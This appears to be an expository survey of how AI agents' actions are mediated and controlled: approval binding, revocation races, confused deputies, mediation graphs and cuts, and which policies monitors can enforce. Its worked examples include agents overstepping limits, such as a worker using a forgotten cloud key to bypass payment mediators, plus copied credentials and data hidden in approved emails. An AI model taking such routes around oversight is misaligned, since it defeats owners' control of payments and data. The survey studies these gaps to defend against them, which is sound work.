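*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release under an approval that the owner then revokes. The service confirms that the software and its destination are unchanged, then deploys the release despite the revocation. This is a "time-of-check to time-of-use" failure, which *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines for agents as a change to the environment after an agent checks something and before it relies on the result.

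In a trace, the withdrawal counts as a refusal. If it happens before the effect and no new approval follows, the old approval no longer counts and the system has broken the second condition. Deng and colleagues produced such a case with Agno, another agent framework. A user confirmed a bank transfer, then sent a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. Agno carried out the old transfer before it processed the message, in all four test cases with each of three models. The pending confirmation was an object separate from the conversation, so the message did not cancel it.

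If the withdrawal and the effect are concurrent, the definition is satisfied even if the owner objects, because the mediator cannot act on a withdrawal it has not received. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar analysis, in which a withdrawal ordered after a durably submitted request is not retroactive. Someone must then find out what happened to the request and cannot presume that it was cancelled. Santos-Grueiro shrinks the window in which this can happen by having the service check authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change. In tests with coding agents that published bug fixes, a service that checked only the state of the resource applied all twelve production writes whose approval had been revoked, while the protected service applied none.

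Rechecking at the last moment still goes wrong if the service checks each fact separately. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket at version 7, for which an owner grants approval 3. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner grants approval 4 for that version and later revokes it. A service that looks for a live approval finds approval 3. If it then looks for evidence that version 8 is current, it finds it in the records for approval 4. Approval 3 is live and version 8 is current, but no live approval covers a change to version 8. The definition excludes this combination because it requires a single decision that allows the effect.

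### An approval for something else

An approval can be current but not cover the action taken, as when an agent with permission to change ticket 42 changes ticket 99 instead. Santos-Grueiro examined seventeen security advisories from three deployed agent products, all for faults that have since been fixed. In twelve, the approval did not cover what the agent executed, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a change that should have invalidated it, such as a rewritten script. The advisories include only faults that were found and reported, so the proportions may not hold for the faults that remain.

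The mismatch can arise even when the visible request stays the same. Zhu and Wang point out that an approval given in a graphical dialog might be reused for an API call with different default settings. They tie each approval to one route. If the agent uses the approval on another route, the system cancels it without carrying out the action and evaluates the new request from the start.

Matching also requires a judgement about which differences matter. Fatmi's mediator reduces each request to a standard form before computing the hash. In the worked example, three versions of an email that differ in field order, a trailing space and an empty extra field all get the same hash. That is sensible for an email, but in a file name a trailing space can identify a different file, and a standard form that drops it would let an approval for one file cover the other.

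### A command that does more than it shows

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which a coding agent asked for permission to install the packages for Vite, a tool for building websites. The approval record named the command correctly, and nobody tampered with the command or swapped it for another. The package manager then ran a script that the project had attached to installation, and wrote a file in the workspace that the record did not mention.

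Zhang and colleagues call an approval closure-bound if its record includes every effect the approved command could lead to. They sort effects into six broad classes, such as file and network. In 111 pairs of approvals and executions, the explicit fields of the record missed at least one class in 40 cases. Adding general knowledge of what such commands do brought this down to 17, and configuration files available before the decision brought it down to 13. They also prove that if two executions look identical in the record but require different decisions, no policy that reads only the record can be right about both, even if it chooses at random.

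Whether the Vite installation breaks complete mediation depends on what the owner protects. If file writes are protected effects, the write needs its own decision or an approval that specifically includes it. Closure-bound approval is weaker because the record may list effects that never happen, and a record listing all six classes would cover anything. The classes are also coarse, since "file" covers both a harmless write to a package folder and an overwritten password file.

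A mediator that checks each effect as the program runs doesn't need to predict them, but someone who approves commands in advance has to rely on predictions. When Zhang and colleagues added predicted effects to the approval records for 17 workflows they had set aside for testing, the number of missing effects fell from ten to three.

### Two permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

The worker is allowed to read the customer list and to write to outsiders. If it reads the list and then writes to an outsider, the list could leave the firm. A separate decision is made before each action, so the trace satisfies complete mediation. The fault lies in the policy, which judges each action alone.

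The owner can also define the protected effect differently. In Zhu and Wang's system, a confidential read returns labelled data, and sending that data to an outside recipient counts as a third effect, disclosure, which needs its own permission. Under that definition, a system that allowed the read and the mail but never decided on the disclosure would fail complete mediation. In a model that counts only the read and the mail as effects, the same execution would show a bad policy rather than incomplete mediation. Zhu and Wang's labels follow data only through declared channels.

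### The confused deputy

Suppose the owner removes the planner's right to pay invoices but leaves the worker's in place. A stranger convinces the planner by email that a bill is due, and the planner asks the worker to pay it. The mediator checks that the worker may make the payment and allows it. Complete mediation holds because the mediator checked this specific payment before it was made, but the planner has still spent money it had no right to spend. In 1988, Norm Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

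Gallo deals with the problem by attaching authority to events as well as to agents. Each event *e* has a set *C*(*e*) of pairs (*o*, *r*), which lists the operations *o* allowed on resources *r* at that point in the execution. The set can allow much less than the agent's credentials make possible. For example, the worker might have the payment password in memory during a step whose set does not include paying.

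The argument requires a model that meets Gallo's two completeness conditions: every protected effect in scope is an event, and every request that caused a protected effect is among that effect's ancestors. Mediation is a separate premise, which requires (*o*, *r*) to be in *C*(*e*) whenever the system accepts an effect *e* that performs operation *o* on resource *r*. It is separate because a logger could meet both completeness conditions without blocking any effect, and a mediator could check every effect without identifying who requested it.

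Gallo then adds a rule that when one event leads to another in the ordinary way, *C* of the later event must be a subset of *C* of the earlier one. Authority can therefore shrink along a causal path but never grow. If an ordinary path leads from the request *q* to an accepted effect *e*, then (*o*, *r*) belongs to *C*(*e*), and therefore to *C* of every earlier event on the path, including *C*(*q*). A confused deputy requires that (*o*, *r*) is not in *C*(*q*), so none can occur on such a path. In the firm, the planner's request does not carry the right to pay, so the worker cannot pay in response to it, whatever rights the worker has for other requests.

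The length of the path makes no difference, even if the planner leaves its request in a database and the worker finds it a month later. The form of the influence doesn't matter either. Gallo takes up a 2016 analysis by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, who showed that an attacker can succeed without giving the deputy a target, by controlling a value that the deputy writes, a condition it tests or some stored state it uses later. Checks on who holds which permission do not stop all such attacks. In Gallo's model, each of these attacks is a path from the request to the effect, and the same proof covers them.

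Tallam applies a similar rule to chains of delegation, where an agent's effective permissions are those that every link in the chain holds. Gallo's earlier paper, *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), also combined shrinking privileges with causal continuity. Gallo's newer model extends the rule to executions that branch and rejoin.

Suppose the owner's request carries two permissions, α for reading the customer file and β for paying invoices. The planner splits the work so that one branch keeps only {α} and the other only {β}. A later step uses the results of both. If that step is an ordinary event, both parents limit its authority, which must lie within {α} ∩ {β}, the empty set. The step may therefore neither read the file nor pay an invoice, although the original request allowed both. Such work can still be legitimate, but Gallo requires an explicit event with its own authorization to combine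 the two permissions, so that they cannot be combined unnoticed when two branches meet in one process.

This rule could be burdensome for language-model agents, because a model's next action may depend on everything in its context. If a stranger's mail counts as a direct cause and carries no authority to pay, an ordinary step that reads it cannot pay anything. That blocks the fraudulent bill, but also any genuine invoice that arrives by mail. A working system would probably have to authorize combinations constantly, and its safety would depend on how carefully a person or program did so. Gallo leaves the general rules for such combinations to future research.

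The theorem does not cover paths that pass through one of these explicit grants, so a careless grant can still let a deputy misuse its authority. It also does not cover causes missing from the model, including physical and covert channels. When permissions pass between systems with different vocabularies, Gallo proves only that a given translation preserves the ordering. A translation that gives a permission too broad a meaning counts as a deployment error. The rule restricts authority, not influence in general, so a payment may go ahead if all its causes carried the right to make it, even if one of them supplied a false amount.

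Gallo's paper is purely mathematical. Its proof assumes complete mediation, meaning that a check precedes every protected effect, but cannot establish that a deployed system meets this condition. Whoever deploys the system has to show that it does and that its causal evidence is sound.

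## When complete mediation can be guaranteed

To show that a particular system has complete mediation, one must argue from its design. The argument needs four premises:

1. Every causal route from the agent to a protected resource passes through the mediator.
2. The agent cannot alter the mediator or forge its approvals.
3. Each approval covers one exact action and works only once.
4. New tools, sub-agents and credentials leave the other three premises true.

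A protected resource is whatever a protected effect changes or discloses, such as the firm's bank account. A causal route is any chain of events by which the agent could cause the effect, and it need not be a network connection. Suppose a nightly script pays every bill listed in a spreadsheet. If the worker can add a line to the spreadsheet, it has a route to the bank account without contacting the payment service. This route passes through the mediator in the sense of premise 1 only if the mediator sits at a point where it can recognise the payment and stop it.

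### Why every effect must have an approval

Suppose the worker causes a payment of 900 euros to a supplier. To reach the bank account, the payment had to pass a point where the mediator lets payments through only with an approval. The worker can neither forge an approval nor change the mediator, so the approval came from the mediator's decision. It covered this exact payment, and nobody had used it before, so it wasn't left over from a smaller bill or last week's invoice. The payment could not go ahead without the decision, so the decision came before the payment, as the first condition of complete mediation requires.

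These premises must hold when the payment is made, and the system may have changed since somebody checked it, so premise 4 is needed. If the other three premises hold when the agents start, and no later change breaks them, they continue to hold until the payment is made.

The premises do not quite guarantee the second condition, which concerns refusals. If the owner withdraws an approval before the worker uses it, the approval still covers one exact action and is still unused. A withdrawal must therefore cancel the approval, and the mediator must check for withdrawals in the same step that lets the payment through, as Santos-Grueiro's protected service does.

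This argument holds whatever the agent intends and however capable it is, provided its capabilities do not break the premises. It covers only effects the agent causes, so the owner can still pay a bill from her own phone. It does not show that the approval was wise.

### Finding the routes that remain

We can check Premise 1 on a graph in which each agent, program, file and service is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first can influence the second. If we delete the points where the mediator decides, any remaining path from the agent to a protected resource is unmediated.

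The firm wants to protect its payments and the mail sent from its own account. Actions can leave the agents' machines through the shell, the browser or the tool gateway, which carries out tool calls. Each of these three can reach both the payment service and the mail server, so there are six routes.

Now suppose the worker finds a forgotten key to a cloud machine that can also reach both services. The worker logs in and leaves a script there that makes the payment. Mediators at the exits check for payments and mails, but this login looks like ordinary web traffic. In the graph, the key adds an arrow from the worker to a machine beyond the exits, which adds two routes, one to each service.

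| Where the mediator decides | Routes left | Routes left with the cloud key |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | 4 | 6 |
| Tool gateway and shell | 2 | 4 |
| Tool gateway, shell and browser | 0 | 2 |
| Payment service and mail server | 0 | 0 |

If the firm checks requests on their way out, it has to know every route they could take and everything they could trigger. Enforcing mediation at the services only requires each service to refuse any request the mediator has not approved, regardless of who sends it or what password they use.

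A cut is a set of points whose removal separates the agents from the resources. The firm's smallest cut has two points. One point is not enough because the route from the gateway to the payment service and the route from the shell to the mail server share no point. In general, by Menger's theorem, the size of the smallest cut equals the largest number of routes that share no intermediate point. Standard algorithms find a smallest cut quickly, even in large graphs.

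A larger cut can take less work to guard than the smallest one. If guarding a service takes five days and guarding an exit takes three, guarding the two services takes ten days and guarding the three exits takes nine. Minimum-cut algorithms can take these differences into account. Sometimes the firm cannot guard a point, for example because a bank runs the payment service and will not change it. The firm can then take the payment password away from the agents and give it to a small program that the firm runs, which becomes the agents' only route to the account. Withdrawing a credential deletes arrows from the graph and often makes a smaller cut possible.

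*Kairos* (2026) limits the paths out of the agent by isolating it and placing a monitor on the host computer. If the isolation leaves no other channel, all the agent's input and output passes through the monitor, whether the agent uses a tool call, the shell or the browser. A monitor inside the harness, by contrast, observes only the actions that the agent declares.

A single checkpoint is of little use if the mediator cannot identify the actions passing through it. For web requests, *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* requires mediation in a tool wrapper, a browser or API layer, a web proxy, or another point where the application has not yet encrypted the request. A monitor with access only to encrypted traffic can block a connection but cannot distinguish a payment from a balance enquiry.

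*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) applies the graph test to agents' tools, the wrappers around them, the programs they can start and the stores they can write to. A class of actions qualifies for preventive mediation only if every reachable path to an equivalent effect goes through the authorization procedure. Someone must therefore judge which effects are equivalent. For example, deleting a supplier's record and overwriting it with blanks are different commands, but a firm would probably want one rule for both. The guarantee depends on that judgement and on the accuracy of the graph, which someone still has to check against the running system.

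### Isolation as a formal premise

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, preprint, October 2026) includes the absence of other routes in a theorem. It describes a sandbox called the Airlock, in which an agent works under a formal contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. With every tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that these clauses will hold throughout the call, in every case that the tool's description allows. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock makes the call only if the proof is correct. The check works even if the agent is malicious, because the agent cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.

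The proof relies on a description of everything that can happen during the call. Suppose the agent can also use the family's payment account directly, and spends past the limit while the Airlock is booking a hotel. If the Airlock's ledger does not record this spending, the ledger is no longer accurate. If it does, then either the tool's description omitted this case and the proof does not apply, or the description included it and no proof of compliance exists. If the agent could overspend this way during every call, the Airlock would have to refuse them all.

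Ciliberto and colleagues therefore assume isolation, meaning that the agent acts only through requests that the Airlock selects. Nothing else it does, whether through files, networks, shared memory or messages, changes the world, the records or a running tool. A tool receives only the input that the Airlock fixed at the start of the call, and the agent's computation does not affect what happens during the call. "The agent" includes the model, the harness and every process they start, so the assumption also covers sub-agents.

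Let *E*ᵅ(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that a call with input *i*, starting in state *s*, can reach state *s*′ while agent α is running. Let *E*⁰(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean the same with no agent running. Under isolation, *E*ᵅ(*i*, *s*, *s*′) implies *E*⁰(*i*, *s*, *s*′) for every agent α. The agent does not change the world, the records or the running tool, and how these develop depends only on their current values and the input. The same events could therefore have occurred without the agent. Engineers can check a tool's description once, with no agent running, and rely on it for every agent.

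Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the protection then holds in the world at every moment from the start of the contract to its end, for every agent and every sequence of requests. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee, which is paid out only if the trip was fully arranged when settlement began. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will ever book the trip.

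Besides isolation, the guarantee assumes that the proof checker is sound and that the Airlock runs as specified and keeps to the contract between calls. The tools' descriptions must also cover what the tools do, the records must stay accurate, and the clauses must be strong enough to imply the protection the family wants. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, but Lean cannot verify that a given sandbox doesn't leak. They did not measure whether agents can find the proofs in time, and leave that to later work.

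In the firm's graph, isolation corresponds to guarding the exits. The paper also has a counterpart to guarding the services, which it calls custody. A payment routine first enters each instruction in a protected register and only then submits it to the provider. Nobody can remove entries, and the provider rejects instructions from anyone else. Every instruction the provider can act on is therefore in the register. If the provider also never charges more than an instruction's limit, then

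total charged ≤ total registered ≤ budget.

If the budget is 2,000 euros and 1,700 is already registered, a new instruction for 400 fails, even if merchants have charged only 1,200 so far. Custody can also protect the account against other people and programs, which isolating the agent cannot do. Isolation isn't strictly necessary, since an agent may keep direct access to a service as long as the tools' descriptions cover everything it could do there and none of those actions would break the contract.

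### Approvals that cover one action

If the mediator carries out each action itself, it doesn't need to send an approval to another machine. When another machine carries out the action, the approval is a message that an agent might copy, alter or save for later. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) requires every protected effect to pass through one trusted component that fails closed. This component ties the action and its parameters to the policy, the current state, the requesting party and a nonce, which is a number meant to be used only once.

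*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint written at a security company, sets out the requirements in more detail. It defines a profile, a list of conditions that an implementation must meet to claim conformance. In the worked example, a treasury request allows a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, to one named recipient. The agent's proposal must specify every detail of the transfer, so it gives the amount as 7,500 USDC and states the recipient, the network and a maximum fee of 25 units. The mediator checks the proposal against two policies and against evidence such as the account balance, and records its decision with a hash of the proposal. The grant, which carries the authority to make the transfer, is issued only after this, in a separate step. When someone presents the grant, the executing interface compares the hash, as in Fatmi's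 design, and rechecks the policies, the evidence and the time limit.

A nonce alone cannot ensure that a grant works only once, because two executing machines could each accept the same nonce unless they check a shared record of those already used. In this profile, a grant starts as "issued" and can become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", all of which are final. Checking the grant, marking it as consumed and making the transfer happen in one indivisible step. If the owner revokes the grant before that step, the transfer fails, which also satisfies the second condition of complete mediation.

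Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials in which 32 requests tried to use one grant at the same time, and exactly one request succeeded in each trial. In another 100 trials, they withdrew the grant while a request was trying to use it, and no request took effect after the withdrawal. These tests used a store in one computer's memory and a stand-in for the transfer. A firm cannot normally update its own record and a bank's ledger in one indivisible step. Ciliberto and colleagues handle a similar problem by recording each payment under an identifier before sending it and reusing that identifier for any retry, so that the provider can recognise a duplicate.

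In Wu and colleagues' account, the protocol requires a valid grant for every use of the executing interface, but the deployment must establish that every path to the protected effect needs such a grant. They prove a result close to the four-premise argument, but it covers only effects that go through the declared interface and assumes that the interface carries out exactly the action in the grant. An agent might still find an administrative interface without checks, call another tool, use a credential it holds independently, or communicate with a component that ignores grants.

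They therefore ask anyone who makes claims about a deployment to state:

- which effects are protected, and which components can produce them
- where the system validates grants
- which components and keys it trusts
- which alternative paths its designers have excluded, and which failures they have left out of the model.

For the firm's payments, this statement would have to mention the forgotten cloud key, so someone would first have to find it.

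### New tools, sub-agents and credentials

A system can lose its guarantee of complete mediation when someone installs a browser extension or the planner starts a sub-agent on a third machine. The firm can repeat the graph test before each change. It can also treat changes as protected effects, so that no agent can install a tool or create a credential without the mediator's approval. Whether a design preserves complete mediation under every change its rules permit is a separate mathematical question.

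For the authority that agents pass on to one another, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves a bound. The user sets a ceiling *B* on what an agent may do, and the agent's current permissions *P* must stay within it. Before an action, the monitor works out the permissions *Req* that the action needs and admits it only if *P* contains them. If *Eff* is the set of effects the action actually has, then

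*Eff* ⊆ *Req* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*.

If every permission that one agent delegates to another lies within a ceiling the user issued, no protected effect can fall outside those ceilings, however many sub-agents there are. At the firm, a worker whose ceiling allows payments of up to 500 euros could not start a sub-agent that pays 2,000 unless the owner had also issued a ceiling allowing that amount.

This theorem assumes complete mediation and a monitor outside the agent's control, so it does not prove that a new sub-agent has no new route. The step from *Eff* to *Req* is also an assumption about the monitor. It rules out effects like the one Zhang and colleagues recorded in a Vite installation, where the command wrote a file that the approval did not mention.

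Software updates can also invalidate a proof. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) presents a gate for always-on agents, with a proof about stored items such as an agent's saved notes. The gate allows an action only if everything that contributed to it came from a trusted source, or if a trusted party has issued a fresh grant for that exact action. If the program cannot list the contributors, the gate refuses. The proof assumes that every read and write of these items goes through one of ten checkpoints. Thirteen automated tests compare the proof's references with the source code of an agent program called OpenClaw and fail if the referenced code changes. As the paper acknowledges, these tests confirm that the cited code exists but do not prove complete mediation. An update could add a read or write elsewhere in the code that bypasses all ten checkpoints, and the thirteen tests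 could still pass.

### Cases with no guarantee

A mediator cannot control authority that the agent already holds. If the worker copied the payment password last month, it can bypass a mediator installed in the tool gateway today by sending requests directly to the payment service. An open login session has the same effect. The firm must change the password and close the session, or have the payment service require the mediator's approval as well.

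Some resources, such as public web forms, accept requests from anyone, and the firm cannot put a mediator in front of all of them. Mediators at the payment service and the mail server protect the firm's money and its mail account, but they do not stop the worker from pasting the customer list into a web form. To protect the list, the firm has to control who reads it or what leaves the agents' machines.

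The graph also doesn't show channels that nobody added to it, and monitoring the system may not reveal them reliably. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* points out that if an effect can occur through an unobserved bypass, the records of normal tool use may look the same whether or not it occurred. The paper's own test for removing an agent's skills requires zero unauthorized effects in a sample, but sets no bound on effects through unobserved routes.

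Data can leave the system through the connection to the language model itself. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the harness puts into the model's input. Ciliberto and colleagues note that this happens even when every tool call carries a valid proof, so the parties have to decide whether the company is a permitted recipient. Data can also leave inside approved messages. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* excludes content hidden in allowed messages from its theorem, so an email that spells out a customer's name in the first letters of its sentences would not count as a disclosure.

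### Limiting the guarantee to named effects

A sceptic can object that no real system fully meets premise 1, so the guarantee would seem to be empty. Machines share processors and networks, and large programs have interfaces that their own developers have forgotten. The package registry at OpenAI was a useful service before agents used it as a way out. A graph contains only the routes that someone thought to include.

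Papers usually limit the guarantee to a stated scope. The theorem in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* covers only effects that appear as events of types on a fixed list. Each such event must reach the monitor before it executes, and must not execute if the monitor denies it. The theorem does not require the agent to be well-behaved, but it does not cover bypasses of the monitor. *Who Holds the Pen?* similarly withdraws its claim for any path on which its audit detects a violation.

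Setting bypasses aside does not show that none exist. A shorter list of effects helps because someone can examine the routes to those effects more thoroughly, but how much it helps depends on the effect. Money leaves the firm's account only when the payment service accepts an instruction, so an unknown channel out of the worker's machine is harmless to the account if the service requires the mediator's approval for every payment. Information is harder to contain because almost anything the worker can influence outside its machine could carry a customer's name. The firm could plausibly obtain a guarantee for its payments, but it would have to keep its secrets away from the agents or accept some risk of a leak.

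## Which policies a mediator can enforce

Even if the firm has achieved complete mediation, so that no payment or mail takes effect unless the mediator allows it, the mediator cannot enforce every policy. It can base each decision only on what the agents have done so far and what they are attempting now, not on what they will do next or what they would have done if the inbox had contained different mail.

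*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what this means for monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break the policy. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms work this way. Compilers and theorem provers instead analyse a program's text, so they can draw conclusions about all its possible executions.

### Why stopping a program enforces only safety properties

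Schneider defines a policy *P* as a test on a set of executions. A system satisfies *P* if the set of all executions it could produce passes the test. Unlike a rule about single executions, such a policy can depend on how executions compare with one another. For example, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a rule that the cryptographic keys used across all of a system's executions must be uniformly distributed, which cannot be checked from any single execution.

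A monitor that can only stop the program can enforce *P* only if *P* meets three conditions:

1. There is a test *p* for single executions, and a system satisfies *P* exactly when each of its executions passes *p*.
2. If a finite execution τ fails *p*, then every execution that begins with τ fails *p* as well.
3. If an execution fails *p*, then some finite beginning of it already fails *p*.

The first condition is necessary because the monitor observes only the execution under way. For the second, suppose the worker must record every payment in the firm's books. The execution then breaks the rule from the time of each payment until the worker makes the entry. If the monitor lets the payment through, the worker might crash before making the entry. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks executions that would have satisfied the rule. The third condition excludes rules such as "no customer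 waits forever for an answer". However long a customer has waited, an answer may still come, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which means that every violation shows up at some finite point and nothing that follows can undo it. Access control is a safety property because each violation ends with an attempt at a forbidden operation. Schneider describes a policy from commerce that a monitor can only partly enforce. Once a customer has paid, the monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

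A monitor that enforces a stricter policy than the intended one still upholds the intended one, because ruling out more executions never breaks a safety property. But it also blocks some acceptable executions, and in the extreme case all of them. Ligatti and colleagues therefore define enforcement as requiring a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if the actions that take effect always obey the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of executions that already obey it. For example, a mediator that refuses all payments is sound for any payment rule that permits making none, while one that allows everything is transparent for every rule.

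### A monitor with two states

Schneider represents safety properties as security automata. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. For the firm's confidential file, the automaton has two states, *unread* and *read*, and starts in *unread*. Reading the file moves it to *read*, and any other step leaves it in *unread*. In *read*, it accepts every step except sending mail, for which it has no transition. The monitor passes each step to the automaton just before the worker takes it, and because a single monitor handles every step, the order of the steps is always clear.

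| The worker attempts to | State before | Result | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| send a mail | unread | allowed | unread |
| read the file | unread | allowed | read |
| pay an invoice | read | allowed | read |
| send a mail | read | no transition, so the monitor stops the worker | |

When a harness refuses a tool call, it usually returns an error to the model, which then tries something else. Schneider finds that letting a monitor notify the program in this way, instead of stopping it, does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. An automaton enforces a rule about sending mail only if "send a mail" covers every way of sending one.

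The construction depends on assumptions about memory, integrity and control. A security automaton may have infinitely many states, but a computer's memory is finite. To keep the worker from paying an invoice twice, for instance, the monitor has to store the number of every paid invoice, in a list that keeps growing. Schneider expects practical policies to need only modest storage. Integrity means that the automaton's input matches what the program actually does, which complete mediation can ensure, and that the program cannot alter the automaton.

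Enforcement assumes that the monitor can stop the program from producing further events. This assumption fails for a rule such as "nobody may be denied the file store for more than 60 seconds", because time is part of the execution and no monitor can stop it. The rule is still a safety property, since a wait of 61 seconds is a violation that nothing can undo. If the rule counts 60 steps of the program instead of 60 seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

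### Events that a mediator can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2012) made this distinction part of the theory. It classifies every event as either controllable, meaning that the mediator can prevent it, or only observable. The passage of time is only observable, and the paper represents it by a *tick* event after each time unit. Most mediators also cannot prevent changes by an administrator, such as giving someone a new role, but they can take these changes into account when deciding on later actions. For example, if the firm's owner withdraws an approval, the mediator can refuse the payment.

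Basin and colleagues call a policy enforceable if some program can perform the mediator's check correctly. Given an acceptable trace and the next event, the program must always return an answer. It must accept any event the mediator can only observe, since refusing it would have no effect. It must accept exactly the traces the policy allows, which covers both soundness and transparency, and these must include the empty trace.

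The first of the two policies compared forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The mediator cannot prevent failures or clock ticks, but it can prevent logins. When it observes a failure, it refuses all logins until it has counted enough ticks, which is four in the formal definition. A failure can occur just before a tick, so three ticks would guarantee little more than two time units.

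The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the trace is still acceptable, because the delivery might come before the next tick. The mediator must also accept a fourth tick, since it cannot prevent one, but a fourth tick without a delivery violates the policy. Therefore, no mediator of this kind can enforce the policy.

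Both policies are safety properties in the usual sense, but a violation of the first is completed by a login and a violation of the second by a tick. Basin and colleagues generalize the definition of safety to account for this difference. Under their definition, every violation must have a finite beginning that no continuation can repair and that does not end with an only-observable event. Only the first policy meets this condition.

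The firm could accept inexact enforcement of the second policy. A mediator that refused every request would be sound, because it would never miss a deadline, but it would block requests that the system would have served on time. The result affects how an owner writes rules. A mediator can enforce "no payment later than an hour after its approval" by refusing late payments, but "every approved payment goes out within an hour" depends on the worker.

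Basin and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether a policy is enforceable if the policy is a regular language, which a finite automaton can recognize. If the policy is enforceable, a program can also construct the enforcement mechanism. The decision problem is PSPACE-complete, so the check may take a very long time for large policies. For context-free languages, which can describe arbitrarily deep nesting, no program can decide enforceability in every case.

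### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitor can either let an action through or end the run when the action would violate the policy. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can also suppress an action without ending the run and insert actions on the program's behalf. This lets them hold an action back and release it later.

This is enough to enforce the rule about the firm's books. Suppose the worker must record each payment immediately after making it. When the worker attempts a payment, the monitor suppresses it but lets the worker continue as if the payment had gone through. When the worker makes the entry, the monitor inserts the payment and then the entry. If the worker crashes in between, neither takes effect. The actions that take effect therefore always obey the rule, and if the worker's attempted actions already obeyed it, the same actions take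 effect in the same order. They may take effect later than the worker attempted them, which Ligatti and colleagues' definition of transparency permits. Ligatti and colleagues compare the technique to database transactions, in which a group of changes becomes visible only when all of them are complete.

A stopping monitor cannot do this, because it has to decide whether to allow the payment before it knows whether the entry will follow. In the 2005 paper, Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce renewal properties. A policy is a renewal property if an infinite execution is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. The monitor holds actions back until they complete an acceptable beginning, then releases them. On an acceptable infinite execution, it always gets another chance to do so. The proof also requires that the empty execution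 is acceptable and that a program can decide whether any given finite execution is acceptable. Every safety property is a renewal property, and if all executions are finite, so is every other property of single executions.

A monitor still cannot enforce some rules about infinite executions. Suppose the worker must eventually close every file it opens. It opens file 1 and file 2, closes file 1, opens file 3, closes file 2, opens file 4, and so on forever. This execution is acceptable because each file is eventually closed. But after the first step at least one file is always open, so a monitor that waits until all the files are closed would hold back every action forever.

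The theorem also assumes that the monitor can suppress and insert every action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to react to the reply, and then decide not to send the email, because there is no reply unless the email is sent. At the firm, the monitor could not hold back a payment if the entry in the books had to include the bank's transaction number. Some actions have a different effect if the monitor delays them, and others need secret keys that the monitor lacks, so it cannot insert them.

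### Information flow and other possible executions

The firm's owner wants to keep the confidential file secret. Suppose the file records whether the firm will be sold. The worker reads that it will be, then writes to a customer that the office opens at nine. If the worker always writes "nine", the mail reveals nothing about the file. If it writes "nine" when the firm will be sold and "ten" when it will not, a customer who knows this code learns the secret. The worker produces the same trace here under either rule, so no test on that trace alone can distinguish the leak from the harmless mail.

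Schneider makes the point with sets of executions. If a system can produce all four combinations of "sold" or "not sold" in the file and "nine" or "ten" in the mail, the customer can infer nothing with certainty, because either mail could accompany either plan. If the system can produce only "sold" with "nine" and "not sold" with "ten", the customer can infer the plan from the mail. Removing two executions has made an acceptable system unacceptable, which could not happen if the policy judged each execution on its own. The absence of information flow is therefore not a property of single executions, so it fails the first of the three conditions. Edit automata cannot enforce it exactly either, because they also work on one execution at a time.

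A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that guarantees no information flows. The two-state automaton does this for the firm's mail by blocking all mail for the rest of the run once the worker has read the file. Mail sent earlier cannot depend on the file's contents. The automaton also blocks harmless mail, including the mail about opening hours, which would make the worker nearly useless for correspondence.

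### Rules about labelled data

A less drastic approach is to track the data an agent uses. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels everything an agent processes. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or it can list the people who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text derived from both. If either document is untrusted, so is the text.

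Nobody can reliably determine which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of the whole input. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the policy. One rule permits consequential actions, such as sending mail, only if the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted. Another permits sending data only if everyone who can read the channel is entitled to read the data. If an agent has read a stranger's mail with hidden instructions, the first rule prevents it from sending anything. Under the second rule alone, the instructions can still influence the agent, but it cannot send data to anyone who is not entitled to it.

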